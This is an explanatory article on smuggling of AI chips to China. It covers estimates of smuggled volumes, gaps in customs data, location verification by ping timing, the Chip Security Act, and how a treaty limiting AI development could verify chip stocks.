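
**(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000**

This covers only the cases that came to light. To include the rest, Epoch divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks anyone has detected, and that share changes the result more than anything else:

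| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1.53 million |

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for diversion. Its central detection rate is 25%, but the main text gives a range of 10% to 80% and a note gives 10% to 60%. The rate draws on figures showing that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch reasons that the rate should be higher than for drugs because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

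The new charges against Liaw suggest that Epoch may have counted some chips twice. Epoch had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, partly because Megaspeed's known suppliers were other companies. If the 1,000 servers sent through Japan held eight Blackwell chips each, the double count could be about 18,000 H100-equivalents, only about 7% of the two cases' combined total.

Epoch calculates its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Its range for 2024 is 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total rises to about 146,000. The simulation can produce much higher totals, because a few very large sellers would add many chips. The Financial Times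 reported that one company sold $400 million worth of chips during a few months of 2025.

Through 2025, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combines this estimate with the diversion estimate by drawing a random result from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. Very high results from both methods rarely coincide, so the combined range is narrower than either original range. But an occasional very high result from one method still raises the average, so the combined median is close to the resale median even though resale has less weight.

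The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch cannot tell how many of the chips on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme. The separate ranges, 180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion and 230,000 to 2.3 million for resale, probably reflect the uncertainty better.

CNAS had made a similar estimate for 2024 alone. Epoch compares the two, with 90% ranges in brackets:

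| 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips because Epoch assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies serve as fronts, buying large volumes and sending some of the chips on to China.

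CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is limited evidence that they are right, because Epoch based much of its resale model on CNAS's and both relied on many of the same news reports. Customs statistics provide a more independent check.

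### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs

Two countries that trade with each other both record the same goods, once as exports and once as imports. Economists compare these mirror statistics to look for smuggling and tax evasion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

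**$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion**

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. But the exporter has a reason to mislead the Malaysian authorities, especially after Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice, as Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* reported in July 2025.

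Some innocent explanations are too small to account for the gap between import and export figures. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures don't. If these added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. Goods can also leave in one year and arrive in the next, but even a full month's imports counted in the wrong year would explain only about $0.16 billion.

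Other explanations could account for much more. Customs offices commonly list imports under the country where the goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia sold servers to a trader in Hong Kong, who resold them to a buyer in Shanghai, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. The two countries might also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts. Goods that are only transferred between planes in Malaysia may not appear in its export figures.

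Analysts can test these explanations by adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, and by comparing broader categories of computer equipment. If the gap nearly disappears, smuggling becomes a less likely explanation. The price per machine would also help, because the Supermicro figures imply about $250,000 for a server with eight AI chips, far more than an ordinary server costs.

If the whole gap consisted of AI servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This can't be added to Epoch's 660,000, which may already include many of the same chips. Some smuggling could also be missing from the gap, because a server falsely described to both customs offices creates no difference between their server figures.

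Records of what enters Malaysia are just as hard to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Smugglers may have bought some of them. But Malaysia was also building large data centres, and buyers were hurrying to import chips before the Biden administration's worldwide limits took effect.

C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. Its September report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), uses Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, and the sellers included them in much larger contracts.

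Kondi also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 per shipment on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

That $13.4 million is less than half a percent of the gap in the customs figures. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents, so the true volume is almost certainly larger. Unlike national totals, this kind of search gives investigators specific buyers and shipments to follow up, but it misses smugglers who leave the chip's name off the form.

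### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

In Huawei's case, a false customer appeared in the records before the chips were made. Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, examined one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had supplied chips with a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. TSMC stopped those shipments and alerted the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

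CSIS later reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies and is about 80% as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

The smuggling estimates don't include these dies. CNAS lists TSMC-made Huawei chips as a separate source of Chinese computing capacity, and cites press reports that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. TSMC's production records could be accurate and still not show that the dies were for Huawei, because they named the company that placed the order. As with Libya's uranium, investigators learned more from examining the material than from reading the paperwork.

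### End-use checks and hidden trackers

The Commerce Department can look for missing chips by visiting the buyer. In these end-use checks, officials confirm that the buyer has the exported item where it said it would be and is using it as promised. American officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's help, which Singapore provided at Megaspeed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, also has few resources. Its budget was $191 million, including about $55 million a year for enforcement, though the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

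A well-designed check can be small. Suppose an inspector has the serial numbers of all 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported, picks ten at random and asks to see them running. If 50,000 are gone, the chance that all ten are present is about 1%. The inspector would learn nothing about the missing GPUs by picking ten from the machines on display. Even with a random sample, the inspector would have to decide whether to believe the company if it said that a chip was in transit or in an unopened box.

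Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China. Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments.

A tracker can provide strong evidence against a particular smuggler. But officials choose suspicious shipments to track, so the results can't show what share of all chips is diverted. Putting trackers in a random sample of shipments would make it possible to estimate that share. If 6 of 200 randomly chosen shipments ended up in China, the diversion rate would probably be between about 1% and 6%. Epoch would learn far more from that result than from a comparison with tax evasion.

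Such a survey would be hard to arrange under American law. Reason explains that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent to track a shipment, and a judge is unlikely to grant a warrant for one picked at random. Server makers could agree to take part, but the tracker would follow only the packaging or the server, so someone could later move the chips without it.

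## Checking the location of exported AI chips

Officials would not need hidden trackers if they could verify a chip's approximate location using the chip itself. Congress is now close to requiring location verification, meaning any method of confirming where an exported chip is after delivery. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message sent over the internet.

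### Timing a reply

Researchers call this ping-based location verification. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which show which chip the key belongs to.
4. The server uses the delay to calculate the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

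Because the number is new each time, nobody can answer with a recording of an old reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and they have to go there and back:

**greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond**

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, it adds 200 km to the calculated limit. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can send a hundred challenges and rely on the fastest reply.

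The calculation fails if the signal travels faster than assumed. Radio links approach 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would set the limit for a 10 ms reply at 1,500 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that private fibre lines can also be faster than ordinary internet connections. This matters if the verifier has used typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate.

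According to IAPS, GPS is accurate to roughly 3–100 m, compared with 10–1,000 km for pings. But GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. Enforcing an export rule often requires knowing only which country a chip is in, or just that it is not in China, so IAPS preferred pings, which are less precise but harder to fool.

### Ruling out China from Singapore

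Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a trusted server in Singapore pings them. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is about 2,200 km away. A reply through fibre would take at least 20 ms from Hainan and at least 22 ms from the mainland.

| Fastest reply | Greatest distance | What the server can conclude |
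|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | The chip is not in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China |
| 21 ms | 2,100 km | The chip is not on the mainland, but could be on Hainan |
| 35 ms | 3,500 km | The chip could be in China, or in Johor with a slow connection |

At the more cautious speed of 300 km per millisecond, the reply would have to arrive within about 13 ms to show that the chip isn't in China. A chip in Johor with a good connection should easily reply in that time.

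The 4 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 400 km of Singapore, not that it is in Johor. That area covers about 500,000 square kilometres and includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. More servers would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them, but they would not identify a building.

A slow reply proves even less. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore in under 26 ms, but a chip in Johor might also take 35 ms if its messages took an indirect route. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is not in Shenzhen, while a slow one only gives investigators a reason to look further. Investigators can also watch for changes in a chip's reply time. If it normally replies in 5 ms and starts taking 35 ms, IAPS suggests that someone may have moved it, though a change in the network could have the same effect.

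The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive within 1.4 ms to show that the chip is outside China. If the chip needs 2 ms to sign, it fails even when it is next to the server, unless the verifier can safely subtract the signing time.

Some chips can already do most of this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, using servers rented from Google. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key.

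IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. Renting existing servers, as in the demonstration, could reduce that cost. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 50 of the eight-chip servers in the Supermicro case.

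### Stolen keys and silent chips

The server checks a key, which shows where the chip is only if the key is still inside it. Someone who extracted the key could answer the server from Malaysia while the chip ran in China. Each chip should have its own key, so a smuggler would have to extract many keys, but a government or a large smuggling ring might think it worth the effort.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tee and Happel proposed identifying chips by their hardware fingerprints instead. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and small physical differences can affect how they behave. A verifier could record a chip's fingerprint before export and compare it during each location check. In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

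Even if a researcher correctly identified 100 out of 100 chips by their fingerprints, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30,000 mistakes among a million exported chips. Fingerprints would also have to stay recognisable as chips aged and ran at different temperatures. Fingerprinting is promising, but it is not yet reliable enough to justify accusing a customer of smuggling.

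An offline chip cannot respond to a ping. Some legitimate data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, so inspectors would have to visit them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that pings also show little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage.

The verifier will therefore have to decide how long a chip can go without reporting its location before suspecting that it was smuggled. Suppose exporters have sold a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them and keep them offline. In any week, 5% of the other 980,000 also fail to report because they are in boxes, under repair or switched off. That makes 49,000 legitimate chips and 20,000 smuggled ones, so only 29% of the missing chips are smuggled. If the verifier waits three months and the share of legitimate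 chips that are missing falls to 0.5%, only 4,900 of them are still missing, and 80% of all missing chips are smuggled. But waiting also gives the smugglers three months to use the chips.

Pings would have helped in both of the big smuggling cases. The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case had no working chips, so they could not have signed a challenge. At Megaspeed, the company whose missing chips Nvidia is still investigating, tens of thousands of chips failing to respond would have stood out, and the explanation that they were still in their boxes would have become less believable each month.

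Pings would help much less with locating chips that smugglers have already brought into China, since the current owners have no reason to install software that reveals where the chips are. Pings would not help locate the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, because those are not American chips and do not have Nvidia's keys.

### Why CSET preferred pings to inspections

The most thorough comparison of the options is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained that they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They looked at five groups of methods:

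- **Physical inspections**, in which someone visits the chips.
- **Mail-in inspections**, in which the owner sends hardware in for checking.
- **Video inspections**, in which the owner shows the chips on camera.
- **Inventory management tools**, which are software for keeping track of a company's machines.
- **Geolocation**, which includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

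Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar similarly worries that an owner could stage a video or generate it with AI.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in these simulations.

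Pings can check chips more often than inspections can, and at lower cost. Suppose 1,000 foreign sites have American AI chips and an inspection costs $20,000. Inspecting every site once a year costs $20 million, and each site is checked on only one day. Running 300 ping servers at $25,000 each costs $7.5 million a year, and they can check every connected chip daily. Doubling the number of checks would add another $20 million a year to the cost of inspections but almost nothing to the cost of pings.

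The comparison is per dollar, so inspections could still find more diverted chips in total. If the inspections in the example found 4,000 and the pings found 3,000, each detection would cost $5,000 by inspection and $2,500 by ping. A government that badly wanted to find the extra 1,000 chips might still pay for inspections.

CSET's result is probably right, because it held across a wide range of scenarios and fits the basic economics. But all 10 million scenarios came from the same model, so a mistake in that model could affect all of them. Feldgoise also said that pings had "serious limitations" and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

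Avellar recommends much the same combination, with pings as the first check and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a small budget. The White House has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar doubts that even this would give it enough resources. Private auditors could do some of the inspections if BIS set up a system to accredit them.

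### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters (2025). The Senate bill covers advanced AI chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

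The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would have to impose this requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

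The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals as the methods in the draft. One of these is enough. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, interprets the bill as leaving the choice to companies in its supportive article *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, whereas Rehman thinks Commerce would choose.

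BIS's choice of which methods to accept could decide whether the Act works. CSET found only two kinds of method good enough, and a company's own statement is not one of them. The buyer in the Supermicro case, which allegedly lied about being the end user, would presumably have signed a false statement about location too. CSET recommends that BIS accept any method that meets CSET's four criteria, which would rule out relying on statements alone.

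Rehman, who has no legal background, also criticises the bill's wording on inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when the auditors are coming has time to prepare, as the replica servers illustrate. The wording still allows Commerce to order surprise visits, so the department could solve this problem in its own rules.

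The original bill gave the government 180 days. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer. But that objection applies to new hardware. IAPS thought companies could introduce location checks on existing chips in as little as six months, so a one-year deadline looks achievable. Rehman considers a year too long, given how fast AI is developing, and wants Commerce to act well before then.

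### Nvidia and the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposes the Act. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and first review whether they were technically feasible. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

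Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff disagreed. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had discussed the technical details with him and said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

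This is one politician's account of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. But Foster has designed computer chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. That December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately.

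Together with the H100 demonstration, this makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company keep track of its chips but will not catch smugglers. Foster said he had not asked Nvidia why it was not voluntarily adopting tools like this to prevent smuggling.

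Nvidia's public objections have been mainly about trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued that nobody should add them. According to Transformer, Nvidia fears losing foreign customers who suspect that the US government can monitor or disable the chips they buy.

Pings do not require a kill switch, and they do not reveal the data a chip is processing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by a group that campaigns for the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

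Foster plans to introduce such a bill next year. It would require operators of advanced GPUs to hold a licence, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. This Act does not require the remote control that some foreign buyers worry about, but Foster's plans give them some reason to worry about later laws.

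### Other supporters and critics

CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more American chip exports with less risk. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

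This argument assumes that buyers will accept the checks. If they saw American chips as surveillance devices, some might turn to Huawei. Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and supply when Transformer considered this objection, so most buyers who want the best hardware would probably tolerate an occasional check. The risk would grow if Huawei caught up.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the Act would create an "attack surface", a new opening for hackers. The risk is real, because any software that answers messages from outside needs protection, but its size depends on the design. A chip that only signs random numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts commands.

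Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is unworkable at scale because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. This objection applies more strongly to following every chip's movements than to occasional checks on whether a chip could be in China. The article also points out that a GPU in Singapore might be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping cannot show which.

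When Congress moved in July 2026 to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The 2027 defence bill

The Act's supporters attached it to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. R Street complains that this has cut short debate on the Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three chip measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the measures needed.

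A senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the US defense bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the text is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news summary, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's measures. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then have to pass both chambers.

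The bill Congress votes on may differ from the March version. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official as saying that negotiators softened at least one of the other chip measures, the one on chipmaking equipment. If the one-year deadline has survived and the bill becomes law this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

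## Finding hidden chips under an agreement to limit AI development

A chip exporter can refuse to supply a buyer whose chips do not respond to pings, but governments that had agreed to limit AI development would have less leverage over each other. Each would need to be confident that the other had no secret stock of chips, including chips that no foreign company had sold. No international agreement currently limits the size of AI models that anyone may train, and the United States and China have so far done little more than talk about AI risks.

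### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the two governments held another AI dialogue in September 2026. President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

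The next round, in Shenzhen in November, was meant to cover the sharing of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

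None of these steps requires either country to declare a chip or admit an inspector. Only researchers' proposals describe what a verified limit would involve.

### The fullest draft

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute is an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The researchers concede that the political will does not exist yet and suggest starting with voluntary disclosures. The current talks are at most the beginning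 of that stage.

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** banned.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check the training code.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** unrestricted.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** banned above 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they considered dangerous because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful.

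Nobody can measure a secret training run from outside, so the draft controls the chips as well. Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

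Larger groups would get there much sooner. The first and last columns below come from the draft's timetable, and the third extends its calculation to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ban:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Draft's target for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
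| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in under two weeks. Dozens of developers had already trained models of the size it would produce, so the breach is less alarming than it sounds. A cluster of 10,000 chips is more worrying, because its owner could use a hundred times the permitted computing power within four months.

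### Declaring and gathering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and give the coalition's technical body a register of them, listing the location, type and number of chips, their connections, and serial numbers where available. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could falsely report working chips as broken and keep them.

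The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's own timetable, which allows two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period is more realistic. Large data centres could stay in place once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment, but the authorities would have to move chips from clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents to monitored sites. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also offer to buy chips or subsidise the electricity.

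Some owners would have a reason not to cooperate. Companies in China may legally own smuggled Nvidia chips, but a register of serial numbers would help American investigators find out who supplied them. Compensation may not be enough to persuade these companies to cooperate. The draft also relies on stings and on watching the black market.

### Counting new chips at the factory

Chips made after an agreement takes effect are easier to track than those made before it. Scher and colleagues propose that monitors follow each new chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever monitoring was impossible. The American and Chinese governments could also cap yearly output, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

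Monitors would keep a balance much like the one at a reprocessing plant. Suppose a packaging plant receives 500,000 processors in a month, ships 480,000 finished chips and reports the other 20,000 as defective. If only 15,000 were really defective, someone has taken 5,000 good chips. At that rate, they would have enough for a cluster of 10,000 in two months. Inspectors could count the rejects and test a random sample of them. They could also check the memory makers' deliveries. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory, anyone who diverted 5,000 chips would also have to explain 40,000 missing stacks.

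Accounting for chips should work better than accounting for dissolved plutonium, because inspectors can count processors and memory stacks. They would also have few places to watch, since TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for chip inspections. It let inspectors monitor former missile factories for 13 years, where they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile. A lorry can carry far more chips than missiles, so chip inspectors would need access inside the plant.

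Most of these plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip plants. China might find that harder to accept, because both it and the United States depend on the chip industry.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, expect factory monitoring to be technically sufficient for now, since governments could halt production if the monitoring failed. They also think a plant able to make leading AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and do not consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules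 at home. Those are large omissions, because a government that wanted hidden chips could order its own factory to supply them.

### China's own factories

That problem is most serious in China, where SMIC makes chips for Huawei, so foreign companies have no records of those sales to hand over. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. Bessent had an interest in presenting American controls as effective, but few outsiders dispute that China's production trails TSMC's.

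For verification, the number of chips matters more than their quality. Analysts can identify a chip factory in satellite images, but they can't see its yield, the share of its chips that work. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large chips on each. At a 50% yield it makes 300,000 working chips, and at 20% it makes 120,000. The building would look the same in both cases, just as a centrifuge hall looks the same however well its centrifuges work.

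Inspectors inside the plant could settle the question quickly, but they would still have to reconstruct its earlier output from production records that the company and the government control. Even a cooperative foreign manufacturer's records can also be wrong, as when TSMC recorded the wrong customer for dies it made for Huawei.

Export controls may make hidden chips harder to find over time. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. If Chinese buyers turn to Huawei as a result, more of China's chips will come from the factories that foreign governments know least about. Access to chips and chipmaking equipment, the draft's main reward for joining, would also be worth less to a country that could make its own.

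### Why old chips are the harder problem

Monitors at chip factories cannot count chips that shipped before the monitors arrived. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from these chips depends on how many are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They are answering the objection that the old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon far outnumber them. The arithmetic supports them. If 200,000 chips as powerful as H100s escape registration and the world's stock then triples, their share falls by two-thirds, but their owner can still reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half.

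A better objection is that chips wear out. If a hidden stock lost 15% of its chips each year and the owner couldn't replace them, only 44% would still work after five years. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, each remaining chip would achieve 243 times as much, and the shrunken stock could achieve over 100 times as much as the original one. Wear therefore helps only if progress in algorithms almost stops, which is one reason the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable.

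### Starting with chips or with buildings

A verifier could look for hidden chips by following sales records or by searching for the buildings that house them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed the possible methods earlier in 2025, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on tracking chips and use satellites mainly as an independent check.

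One of their reasons is that a chip's history starts at one of a few companies. Investigators can ask Nvidia, Huawei and the server makers whom they supplied, whereas someone looking for buildings has to start with the whole country. The Megaspeed case supports this, because the import total revealed a gap of 50,000 chips that no satellite image would have shown. But investigators still don't know where those chips are, or whether all of them are missing.

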